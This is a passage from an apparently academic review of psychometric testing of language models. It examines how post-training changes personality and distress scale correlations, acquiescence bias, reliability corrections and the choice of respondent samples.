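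That correlation was .52 in base models and .30 in tuned models. Part of it comes from acquiescence, because a model that agrees with everything will score high on both scales. The researchers measured acquiescence with two pairs of contradictory items, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". They then calculated the partial correlation, which estimates how A and B would correlate among models with the same acquiescence score $Q$:

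$$r_{AB\cdot Q} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AQ}\,r_{BQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{BQ}^2)}}$$

Adjusting for acquiescence lowered the correlation from .52 to .26 in base models and from .30 to .06 in tuned models. The gap between the groups barely changed (.22 before and .20 after).

This gap is less certain than the researchers' conclusion suggests. In a rough test that treats the models as independent, the gap is 1.8 standard errors before the adjustment and 1.4 after, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Many models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

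### Changes within pairs

In the paired comparison, B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. Its average change across all pairs was +.20, and the average was positive in all 11 organisations. The average change in A was only +.04, with a confidence interval from .00 to .09, and it was positive in just seven organisations.

Individual models changed a lot on A, even though the average is small. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored .47 on A before post-training and .08 after, while its B score hardly moved (.49 and .47). The tuned version agreed with the distress items much more when asked to answer as a typical human than when it answered for itself. The base version showed no such difference. Attribution gating should produce this pattern, but the previous generation's 30-billion-parameter model moved the other way, from .35 to .42 on A.

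If post-training affects A and B through separate processes, the size of the change in one should not predict the size of the change in the other. Across the 67 pairs, the two changes correlated at .26, and at −.03 after adjusting for changes in acquiescence. The correlations with model size also fit this view. Larger tuned models scored lower on A (r = −.42), but larger base models did not (r = .11). The researchers suggest that this is because developers place stricter limits on their most capable models. They noticed the pattern with model size only during the analysis, so it needs confirmation in new models.

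Comparing average scores before and after post-training requires measurement invariance. The researchers tested for metric invariance (equal loadings) and rejected it (p ≈ .0002), mainly because A's items load more weakly in base models. B's loadings were nearly equal, and the researchers conclude that its scores are comparable and its rise can be interpreted. But comparing averages also requires equal item intercepts. If tuned models rate B items higher for reasons unrelated to the underlying dimension, B's average will rise without any change in that dimension. Switching from constrained decoding to the tuned models' normal chat format could have this effect.

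A's average is especially hard to interpret. After post-training, models agreed more with every group of distress and flaw items, but also with the reverse-keyed items about staying calm and in control. These changes mostly cancel out in the total score, and they look more like a greater tendency to agree than a change in reported distress.

### When the scores change during post-training

The OLMo models allow a more detailed comparison because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases versions from several stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning come preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check automatically. The researchers conclude that A moves mainly during supervised fine-tuning and that later stages refine the result. The published scores for three series support this only in part:

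| Series and scale | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, A | .24 | .48 | .47 | .48 |
| OLMo 2 13B, B | .14 | .72 | .66 | .65 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, A | .56 | .52 | .57 | .56 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, B | .53 | .72 | .67 | .65 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, A | .55 | .46 | .46 | .38 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, B | .51 | .62 | .75 | .64 |

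OLMo 2 13B fits the claim very well, since A doubles during supervised fine-tuning and then stays almost the same. In Olmo 3 7B, A hardly changes at any stage. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which learned to reason at length before answering, A falls by .09 during supervised fine-tuning and by almost as much during reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a later release with a longer run of reinforcement learning, A is only .25. Reinforcement learning can therefore change A considerably, at least in reasoning models.

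The first step in each series also coincides with the switch from constrained decoding to the chat format. Some of the jump from .24 to .48 could come from this switch, which would make supervised fine-tuning look more important than it is. Giving the base and fine-tuned versions the same raw prompt would separate the two effects.

These sequences show when a model's scores change, but not when A and B separate. Measuring separation requires correlating scores across many models, and too few models have published versions from each stage to do that.

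### Why distress and warmth correlate positively

The positive correlation between A and B shows that the general factor in base models differs from the desirability factor that the merging view predicts for tuned models. Most items in A are undesirable and most in B are desirable. If models differed in how favourably they described themselves, those that scored high on B would score low on A, and the correlation would be negative.

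In the simple model from the section on merging, $V_d$ is the variance of a desirability part shared by all traits and $V_s$ is the variance specific to each trait. Here the desirability part would raise B and lower A, so their correlation would be

$$r_{AB} = -\frac{V_d}{V_d + V_s}$$

In base models, A and B correlate at +.52. Differences in desirability large enough to produce the correlations of .92 that Zierahn and colleagues found between four Big Five traits would instead make A and B correlate at −.92. A base model that agrees that its heart races is also more likely to agree that little things make it happy. The general factor therefore runs from rejecting such statements to accepting them, whether or not they are flattering.

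The researchers interpret it as a single willingness to claim inner experience. Acquiescence would produce a correlation of the same sign, because 20 of the 24 items on each scale are positively keyed. The partial correlation of .26 suggests that acquiescence does not fully explain the result, but the four-item index used to control for it is noisy and may not remove all of the bias.

The sign of the correlation between A and B also matters for the merging view. After adjustment for acquiescence, the correlation is .06 in tuned models, so they show no sign of a strong desirability factor either. This does not directly contradict the merging of Big Five scales, because the items and models were different. But if post-training produces one desirability factor that affects self-descriptions in general, distress and warmth should also have been clearly negatively correlated here.

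### Correcting for noise

Base models give noisier answers, which could hide a strong relationship between A and B. The attenuation formula from the previous section can correct for this. The researchers report the necessary figures separately for the base models, the 69 tuned models they ran themselves, and the 32 tuned models they reached through an online service. They also ran the base models themselves, and they ran each of the 69 tuned models with its own chat template, the formatting it learned to expect in training.

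| Group | Models | Alpha, A | Alpha, B | Observed A–B correlation | Corrected A–B correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 82 | .62 | .69 | .52 | .80 |
| Tuned, chat template | 69 | .74 | .76 | .13 | .17 |
| Tuned, hosted | 32 | .95 | .86 | .63 | .70 |

The correction strengthens the evidence that base models fuse the two scales. The corrected correlation of .80 means that, apart from random error, A and B rank the base models in much the same order. Better reliability alone would have raised the observed correlation after post-training, but in the chat-template group it fell from .52 to .13, so the view that post-training mainly removes noise does not hold for these scales.

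The correction removes only random error, not acquiescence, but the published figures allow a rough estimate that corrects for both. If acquiescence correlates equally with the two scales, the fall from .52 to .26 implies that this correlation is about .59. Removing that share of the variance leaves reliabilities of about .41 for A and .52 for B, which give a corrected partial correlation of about .56. The same calculation for all the tuned models gives less than .1. On these assumptions, a substantial relationship remains in base models and almost none in tuned ones.

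The main problem for the claim of separation is that A and B separate in the chat-template models but not in the hosted models, which are also tuned. In the hosted models, the corrected correlation between A and B is .70, nearly as high as in the base models. In a rough test, the hosted and chat-template models differ by 2.7 standard errors, the same as the difference between the base and chat-template models.

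The researchers reply that this reflects the composition of the groups. They attribute part of the base models' correlation to acquiescence and describe the hosted models as exclusively large frontier releases, but their own list of hosted models includes tuned Llama, Gemma and Ministral models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The argument about composition is still partly right. For 27 of the 32 hosted models, the published scores give a correlation of .66. Leaving out the three with the lowest A scores (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Kimi K2 Thinking) reduces it to .25. These three also have the lowest B scores in that set, so much of the correlation comes from a few models that scored low on distress and relatively low on warmth.

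Those models were also post-trained. If a developer trains a model to be cautious about claiming any inner life, both scores can fall, and a group that contains a few such models will show a strong positive correlation. Across the 41 models in the development sample, all accessed online, the correlation is intermediate, at about .31. Post-training can make A and B independent, but whether they are independent in a given sample depends on which models it includes.

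### Scales chosen because they separated in tuned models

The way the researchers built the scales favours their conclusion. They found A and B in the answers of 50 tuned models, then selected original items that correlated at least .45 to .50 with the intended axis and less than .30 with the other. When choosing between wordings of an item, they also penalised correlations with the other scale.

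This procedure removes items that connect distress and warmth in tuned models, but not necessarily those that connect them in base models. The two kinds of model could have the same number of connecting items, but different ones. Dropping only the tuned models' connecting items would then produce a low A–B correlation in tuned models and leave a high one in base models, even if distress and warmth were equally fused in both across the original items.

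The researchers checked their initial selection by repeating it on half of the models and testing it on the other half. The average correlation was .75 for A but only .39 for B, with wide variation between splits. They also paraphrased each item and wrote a new item on the same topic without looking at the original wording. For B, scores from the new items correlated at .79 or more with the original axis, while the new A items correlated at only .21 with the original B axis. The researchers report that only two of the models they ran themselves were also in the development sample, so the low correlation in the chat-template group comes almost entirely from new models. The hosted group shares more models with the development sample.

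These checks make it unlikely that the separation in tuned models is an accident of the first 50 models or of particular wordings. The comparison with base models is still unfair, because the researchers used only tuned models to select the items and to define the topics for the new items. A fairer test would give the full pool of 1,308 items to both groups, select one pair of scales from the base models' answers and another from the tuned models', and test both pairs in new models of each kind. If base models fuse dimensions that post-training separates, scales that are distinct in tuned models should correlate strongly in base models, while scales that are distinct in base models should remain distinct after post-training. If each pair instead separates only in the kind of model used to select it, post-training has rearranged the dimensions without increasing their number.

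## The view that response bias produces most of the apparent structure

A model that tends to agree with everything will rate itself as talkative, quiet, anxious and relaxed. Its answers are consistent, but they depend on the rating scale rather than on what the statements mean. If models differ in this tendency, their answers to all the items will vary together, and a factor analysis will find a factor even when the models have no measurable traits. On this view, response biases produce most of the structure researchers have found in language models. A difference between base and tuned models could then mean only that post-training had changed the biases.

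### How acquiescence creates correlations

Suppose that each answer, measured from the average answer to that item, is the sum of a trait, acquiescence and random error:

$$x_{ij} = k_j\,\theta_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is respondent $i$'s position on the trait, $b_i$ is their acquiescence, and $k_j$ is 1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait raises the ratings of positive items and lowers those of reverse items, while acquiescence raises both. Recoding the reverse items makes the trait point the same way everywhere, but it also flips the sign of acquiescence on those items. For a scale with $n$ items, $n_r$ of them reversed, the total score is

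$$S_i = n\,\theta_i + (n - 2n_r)\,b_i + \sum_j k_j\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Now take two such scales that measure unrelated traits, and let the trait, acquiescence and error each have a variance of 1. The scales share nothing except $b_i$, so they correlate at

$$r = \frac{(n-2n_r)^2}{n^2 + (n-2n_r)^2 + n}$$

With ten positively keyed items per scale, this correlation is 100/210, or .48. If half the items are reversed, acquiescence cancels out and the correlation is 0. Each item has a variance of 3, so Cronbach's alpha is $\frac{10}{9}(1 - \frac{30}{210}) = .95$ for the positive scale and $\frac{10}{9}(1 - \frac{30}{110}) = .81$ for the balanced one. The last column below gives alpha for items that measure no trait.

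| Reverse items out of ten | Correlation between unrelated traits | Alpha | Share of score variance due to the trait | Alpha without any trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .48 | .95 | 48% | .91 |
| 1 | .37 | .92 | 57% | .81 |
| 3 | .13 | .85 | 79% | .26 |
| 5 | .00 | .81 | 91% | −1.11 |

Alpha is highest where the scale measures the trait worst. In the balanced scale, acquiescence lowers alpha by making positive and reverse items disagree, but its effects on the two kinds of item cancel out in the total score. A strongly negative alpha, like the one for PaLM 62B's conscientiousness answers, can therefore be a sign of strong bias. Acquiescence similarly distorts measurement in people. According to *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024), scales made of reverse items had validity coefficients almost twice as large as those made of positive items, and correcting for acquiescence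 brought the two closer together.

Acquiescence, like desirability, affects these correlations only if models differ in it. The sign of a correlation helps to tell the two biases apart, as it did for distress and warmth. If neuroticism is among the merged traits in the sample of 244 models and correlates negatively with the others before any scores are reversed, acquiescence is an unlikely cause.

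### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of acquiescence in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to three tuned models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. For each model, they recoded the reverse items and subtracted their average score from that of the positive items. A respondent who strongly agreed with every item would score 4, and one who answered opposite items consistently would score about 0.

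The average agree bias in a sample of about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and the other two models scored about 1.5. This index can reflect trait scores as well as acquiescence, because it averages over all five traits. A model with high scores on traits that have mostly positive items, and low scores on traits that have mostly reverse items, would get a positive value even if its answers never contradicted each other.

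They then tested the five-factor structure with the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI. To create variation, they gave each model 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. The table shows the results when every item appeared in a new conversation. The human value in the last column comes from the 50-item questionnaire.

| | Average alpha | Average CFI, one factor for one trait | CFI, all five factors |
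|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | .85 | .47 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .71 |

The language models' alphas look acceptable, but the five-factor model fits their answers very badly. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the alphas can't be meaningfully interpreted without a factor model that fits adequately. In a components analysis, positive and reverse items should load in opposite directions. GPT-4 showed a limited tendency towards this pattern, and the other two language models showed none.

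The human fit is also poor by the usual standard of .95, but it becomes acceptable or nearly so once the factor model includes three narrower facets per trait and an acquiescence factor. For the language models, the software could not find a solution to that extended model. This does not prove that correcting for acquiescence would have failed, because 100 rows are few for such a complicated model. Without the acquiescence factor, splitting each trait into facets lowered GPT-4's CFI from .74 to .50. Such a large fall should be impossible if the facets can correlate freely, because a single factor is the special case in which they correlate perfectly. Some of the poor fit may therefore come from how the factor models were specified or estimated.

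### Trait and bias in 56 tuned models

The strongest evidence for the response-bias view comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 tuned models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, and compared them with 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, with greedy decoding.

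Their equation for an answer is the one above, with the midpoint of the rating scale, $m$, written out:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

They call $b_i$ a directional response bias. It is broader than acquiescence because it can point either way and includes a preference for a particular answer label. To separate it from the trait, they averaged each model's raw ratings of positive items, $F_i$, and of reverse items, $R_i$. The trait pushes these two averages apart and the bias moves them together, so

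$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m$$

For example, a model that averages 4 on positively keyed neuroticism items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

The same logic gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent and each average covers many items, the correlation between $F$ and $R$ across respondents is

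$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If respondents differ only in the trait, $\rho$ is −1 and the bias share is 0. If they differ only in bias, $\rho$ is 1 and the share is 100%. Meyer and colleagues found strongly negative correlations in people and strongly positive ones in models:

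| Correlation between positive and reverse items | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | .63 | .57 | .74 | .55 | .59 |
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

The bias share estimated from these correlations is 81–90% in the models and 9–16% in people. Excluding the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items lowers the models' share only to about 78–87%.

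Trouble with negation does not explain the result. When the researchers removed reverse items that contained a negation, the correlations changed by only −.03 to +.08.

A bias share is a ratio, so it depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. Suppose bias has a variance of 0.10 in both people and models. If the trait variance is 0.90 in people, their bias share is 10%. If it is only 0.02 in models, their share is 83%. Developers could therefore produce a high bias share by training models toward similar personalities. The models in this sample clustered near the midpoint of each trait, so a lack of trait differences probably explains part of the contrast with people.

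It does not explain all of it, because the biases of many models were also large in absolute terms. The proprietary models were closer to people. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. They look worse against the average human profile, but that comparison is harsh because the biases of yea-saying and nay-saying people cancel out in an average.

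Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between bias size and log parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25 and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Bias therefore seems to decline with capability, but it is hard to say how fast with only ten proprietary models.

The decomposition counts a preference for desirable answers as part of the trait, because a flattering self-description requires agreeing with some items and disagreeing with others. The shares of 81–90% therefore do not include desirability bias. If the models had differed greatly in how strongly they prefer desirable answers, $\rho$ would have been negative. This limits how much a desirability factor can explain among these 56 models, but one could still exist within the remaining 10–19%. The analysis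 also treated each trait separately, so it does not show how many factors would remain after removing the bias.

### Response orthogonality and reliability

Meyer and colleagues call the share of items on which trait and bias pull in opposite directions an instrument's response orthogonality. For a questionnaire with mostly positive items, this is the share $p$ of reverse items, and it is highest when half the items are reversed. For a long scale, the average correlation between recoded items is approximately

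$$\bar r \approx \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

If the trait dominates, $\bar r$ hardly depends on $p$. If bias dominates, it should fall from a high value at $p = 0$ to almost zero at $p = .5$.

The study tested this by adding 24 measures of risk preference, both questionnaires and choices between gambles. In a choice task, an item counts as reversed if the risky option is not labeled "B", so a preference for risk and a preference for "B" lead to different answers. Across all 29 instruments, response orthogonality correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. Instruments with almost no reversed items had an average correlation of .61 and alphas from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one alpha was as low as −.52.

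The instruments differ in content as well as keying, but content is unlikely to explain the pattern because people who took the same instruments showed a much weaker relationship (−.41). The models' relationship remained strong, between −.83 and −.95, in ten variations of the procedure, which changed whether the prompt included earlier items, whether the researchers used the model's written answer or its probabilities, and the order of the answer options.

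A researcher could therefore change a model's apparent personality by choosing which items to score. When Meyer and colleagues scored each model once with only the positive items and once with only the reverse items, many models' two profiles clearly differed, while the average human profile hardly changed. In a factor analysis, such a bias would appear as a factor on which all the raw ratings load in the same direction.

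### What follows for base models

All 56 models were tuned, so the study provides no bias share for base models, but the algebra still applies to them. On an inventory with mostly positive items, acquiescence could produce a high alpha or a strong intertrait correlation in a base model, and a change in either after post-training could come from a change in how much acquiescence varies. In the example with ten positive items, raising the variance of acquiescence from 0 to 1 raises the correlation between two unrelated traits from 0 to .48, so the traits would appear to merge, or to separate if the variance fell instead. When Plisiecki and colleagues adjusted for acquiescence, the correlation between distress and warmth fell by about half in base models, so acquiescence had inflated at least that correlation.

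Response bias may account for a different share of the apparent structure in base models than in tuned ones, and post-training may change the bias itself. Sühr and colleagues suggested that preference training might cause the bias toward agreement, because human raters may prefer models that agree with them. Meyer and colleagues doubt this explanation because some of their models leaned toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Post-training could still produce both biases if developers' methods push models in different directions, and only a comparison with the base models can settle whether it does.

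The best available comparison uses questions about facts, not personality. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 base and tuned models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. The questions covered topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The paper measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter and repeated each question with the options in different orders. A model that responded only to content would choose the same option whatever its letter, so across all the orders it would choose each letter equally often. The paper calls the excess probability of the letter A the model's A-bias.

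Every model had a substantial bias toward the label A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. The researchers suspected that models favored A because it often begins English sentences. The letter I begins them even more often, and when the researchers replaced the label B with I, small models preferred I. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, weakened the label bias somewhat, but models then depended more on an option's position.

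Base and tuned models did differ once the researchers averaged over the orders to remove these biases. The base models then gave almost equal probability to every option, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, though they were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census results. GPT-4 matched people most closely, but its answers were closer to the census results than to equal probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

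A personality questionnaire normally lists the options in the same order for every item. A bias toward option A therefore amounts to acquiescence if A means "strongly agree" and to the reverse if A means "strongly disagree". The census results suggest that post-training adds some sensitivity to content but leaves the label bias about as strong. If the same is true of personality items, bias would account for an even larger share of the systematic differences among base models than among tuned ones.

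That extrapolation is uncertain. A census question about an unspecified person gives a base model little information, so nearly equal probabilities may be a reasonable answer to some questions. The models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4, are also old. Post-training may also affect other biases differently from A-bias. Tjuatja and colleagues compared nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarises their results as showing that preference training made models less sensitive to wording that biases people but more sensitive to changes that should not matter.

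### Children's answers as a human parallel

In people, correcting for acquiescence can recover a factor structure that at first seems missing. In *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports*, Soto, John and colleagues (2008) analysed BFI answers from 230,047 people aged 10 to 20. Acquiescence varied twice as much among ten-year-olds as among twenty-year-olds.

The researchers measured acquiescence with 16 pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". A consistent person's ratings of such a pair balance out, so a high average over all 32 items indicates acquiescence. For each person, they subtracted this average from every answer and divided the result by the standard deviation of the 32 items, a procedure called ipsatisation. They didn't use the average of all 44 items because every BFI scale has more positive than reverse items, so subtracting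 that average would also remove some of the personality differences the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

Before the correction, a components analysis of the twenty-year-olds' answers gave the Big Five and a smaller sixth component, on which 38 of the 44 items loaded positively. The correction removed the sixth component. In the ten-year-olds' uncorrected answers, one component combined items about conscientiousness and calmness, and another combined items about carelessness and anxiety, so conscientiousness and neuroticism did not have separate components. After the correction, 43 of the 44 items loaded most strongly on the intended component, up from 34. Congruence with the twenty-year-olds' components was at least .93, up from a minimum of .83.

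One of the children's two mixed components contained mostly desirable items and the other mostly undesirable ones, so they could easily be mistaken for evidence of a desirability factor. Acquiescence can also create this split, because it weakens the negative correlations between opposite items that should keep each trait's items on the same component. Merged traits in a language model could have the same cause.

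The correction changed the correlations between trait scores much less, by .02 to .06, because the BFI has enough reverse-keyed items to cancel much of the acquiescence when the items are added up. A bias can therefore distort an analysis of individual items while leaving the correlations between traits almost intact.

Some differences between the age groups also remained after the correction. The average correlation between items on the same scale rose from .23 at age 10 to .36 at age 20, while the average correlation between traits, adjusted for unreliability, fell from .30 to .18. Older respondents answered more coherently and distinguished the traits better, and acquiescence explained only part of the change. The same could be true of tuned models compared with their base models.

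### What survives a correction

Some results for language models are hard to explain by acquiescence. Serapio-García and colleagues also used the IPIP-NEO with 60 items per trait, and varied the prompts given to a single model. According to Meyer and colleagues, between 40% and 60% of the items on each of these scales are reverse-keyed. Suppose that all the variation came from acquiescence, with no trait and no error. With 40% of the items reversed, the formula for alpha then gives

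$$\alpha = \frac{60}{59}\left(1 - \frac{60}{(60-48)^2}\right) = .59$$

This is the highest alpha that acquiescence can produce if it affects all items equally, and error or more balanced keying would lower it. Five of the six tuned models in the table of base-tuned pairs had conscientiousness alphas of .84 or more, so their answers must have depended on the content of the items. Only Mistral 7B Instruct, at .53, was below the limit.

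This is consistent with the finding that bias accounts for most of the differences between 56 models, because a tuned model may respond to the content of different biographies, while different models without a biography differ mainly in bias. The high alphas also do not show that the five traits are distinct.

Acquiescence also cannot explain the low neuroticism scores of tuned models on the BFI. Most items on that scale describe being tense or worried, so a tendency to agree would raise the score.

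Researchers who check whether other results hold after adjusting for acquiescence often have only a few antonym pairs (pairs of opposite items). Plisiecki and colleagues used two. In the worked example above, an index based on two perfect antonym pairs is the sum of acquiescence, with a variance of 1, and the average of four random errors, with a variance of 0.25. Its reliability is therefore 1/1.25, or .80, so a fifth of the variance in acquiescence remains after the adjustment. The false correlation of .48 between two positively keyed scales would fall only to .15. With 16 pairs, as in the study of young people, it would fall to .03.

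The adjustment works less well when acquiescence is weaker. If the variance of acquiescence is 0.25 instead of 1, the false correlation is .19, and adjusting with two pairs lowers it only to .10. A small correlation that survives in a base model could therefore just be leftover acquiescence.

Two pairs may also fail to represent the rest of the questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one inventory than between inventories or between questionnaires and choice tasks, so an index from a pair about anxiety might not capture the bias in items about finding meaning in life. A model can also contradict itself for reasons other than bias, such as answering at random or treating "anxious" and "relaxed" as describing different situations.

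No correction can recover a trait from a model that gives the same rating to every item. Ipsatisation cannot even produce a score for such a model, because it requires dividing by the standard deviation, which is zero.

Scoring errors can also distort the measure of acquiescence. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as survey respondents, describes a dataset in which the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items had already been recoded but the models' answers had not. The original analysis also measured acquiescence as the average rating of positive items minus that of reverse items. In raw ratings, this difference is high for a respondent who answers according to the content and zero for one who agrees with everything, so it measures almost the opposite of acquiescence. Correcting both errors lowered the estimate for GPT-5.4-mini from 1.29 to 0.21 standard deviations.

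A balanced inventory avoids most of these problems because the bias cancels out without having to be estimated. Good reverse items are hard to write, however, and Meyer and colleagues propose an easier alternative, which is to reverse the order of the answer options for half the items on each scale. They have not tested this method. It could cancel a preference for a particular label or position, but not a tendency to agree with statements, because a model with that tendency would choose "agree" wherever it appeared.

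## Which respondents the correlations are computed over

Two traits can be correlated in one set of respondents and unrelated in another. Rentfrow and colleagues found that correlations grew, and one changed sign, when they analysed British districts instead of individual people. In studies of language models, a respondent can be a model, a character that a model plays, a single run, or a copy of a model with extra training. The studies behind the five views used different kinds of respondents, so some of their disagreements may have little to do with post-training.

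### Four kinds of sample

When each respondent is a different model, a factor describes how models differ from one another. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses such a sample, made up of 50 tuned models.

In a persona sample, one model answers in the role of many characters. A factor then shows which traits the model gives to the same character. The factor depends on what the model has learned about people and on what the researcher wrote in the persona descriptions.

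In a sample of repeated runs, one model answers the same questions many times, and a factor shows which answers fluctuate together. Answers can only fluctuate together if something connects them within a run, such as a shared conversation. Contreras asked every item in a new conversation, so nothing connected a model's answers within a run, and the correlations between items across that model's runs should be about zero. His 375 rows therefore reflect almost only the differences between the 25 models. When he replaced them with one row of averages per model, the factors were almost the same, with congruences of at least .990.

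In the fourth kind of sample, the respondents are fine-tuned variants of a model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained copies of a model to show different traits and treated each copy as a respondent. A factor in this sample shows which traits change together when training changes one of them.

| Respondents | Study | Rows | Base and tuned models compared? |
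|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | average scores only |
| Different models | Meyer and colleagues | 56 models | no, all tuned |
| Different models | *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* | 50 models | no, all tuned |
| Different models | Plisiecki and colleagues | 82 base and 101 tuned models | yes |
| Personas | Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 prompts per model, from 50 biographies | yes, six pairs |
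| Personas | Hsu and colleagues | 272 students per model | yes, seven pairs |
| Personas | Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | no, all tuned |
| Repeated runs | Contreras | 30 runs of each of 25 models | no, all tuned |
| Repeated runs, mixed with different models | Han and colleagues | 27 runs of each model | yes, six pairs |
| Mostly fine-tuned variants | Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 per model | yes, one pair |

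The evidence that post-training separates dimensions comes from differences between models, while the evidence that it strengthens correlations or makes answers more reliable comes mostly from personas. These results could therefore all be correct.

### Why the samples can disagree

Suppose several models each play many personas several times. The score of model $m$ as persona $p$ in run $r$ has three varying parts:

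$$X_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_{mp} + R_{mpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is the model's own tendency, $P_{mp}$ is the effect of the persona on that model, and $R_{mpr}$ is the fluctuation between runs. With five traits, each part has its own five-by-five matrix of variances and covariances. If the parts are independent, the matrices add up:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_M + \Sigma_P + \Sigma_R$$

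The three matrices need not be similar. For example, models with more assistant training might score higher on openness and lower on neuroticism, giving a correlation of −.60 across models. Each of those models might also portray artists as open and anxious, giving a correlation of +.30 across personas. If models and personas contribute equal variance to each trait and scores do not vary between runs, a table with one row per persona per model gives a correlation of −.15, which describes neither the models nor the personas.

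### A general factor from pooling base and tuned models

Combining base and tuned models in one sample can create a correlation that neither group has. Suppose two traits are uncorrelated among base models and also among tuned models, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Post-training raises the average of both traits by $d$ standard deviations. In an equal mixture, the base models lie on average $d/2$ below the overall mean and the tuned models $d/2$ above it. This adds $d^2/4$ to the variance of each trait and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation is

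$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

The last row below applies this to five traits that all shift by the same amount, with neuroticism reversed so that a high score is desirable.

| Shift $d$ in standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two traits in the pooled sample | .00 | .20 | .50 | .69 |
| Variance explained by the first component of five traits | 20% | 36% | 60% | 75% |

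With a shift of two standard deviations, a researcher would find a strong general factor even though the traits are unrelated within each group. The factor does distinguish base models from tuned ones, but it does not show that a tuned model with higher agreeableness than other tuned models also has higher conscientiousness.

If the traits already correlate at $\rho$ within each group, the pooled correlation is

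$$r = \frac{\rho + d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

This helps in judging the correlations of .92 that Zierahn and colleagues found. Suppose their analysis pooled base and instruction-tuned models. If the traits were uncorrelated within each group, producing .92 would take a shift of almost seven standard deviations, which seems too large. If the traits already correlated at .80 within each group, a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations would be enough. Pooling can also hide a relationship. If two traits correlate at .50 in both groups, and post-training raises one by 1.4 standard deviations and lowers the other by the same amount, their pooled correlation is zero.

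There is some evidence that the two groups differ. In a two-dimensional map of clinical questionnaire profiles in *MindShift*, models without instruction tuning were clearly separated from their tuned versions. The map shows which profiles are similar but does not give a value for $d$. Pooling also adds to the correlation between two traits only if the groups differ on both. In the pairs that Plisiecki and colleagues studied, average warmth rose much more than average distress, so pooling should add little to the correlation between those two scales.

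Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing the groups separately or subtracting each group's average before calculating correlations, but only for groups they know about. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that newer models scored lower on two behavioural factors, talkative (r = −.36) and responsible (r = −.68). Two traits with these correlations to release date, and no other connection, would still correlate with each other at .36 × .68 = .24. Pooling tuned models from several years can therefore produce correlations between traits, even without base models in the sample. The researchers suspect that the decline comes from newer post-training methods for agents, which reward brief and planned work.

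### How post-training changes a persona sample

Giving the same personas to both models in a pair may not solve the pooling problem, because the tuned model may portray those personas quite differently from its base model. The two sets of answers can then differ in range and in their correlations.

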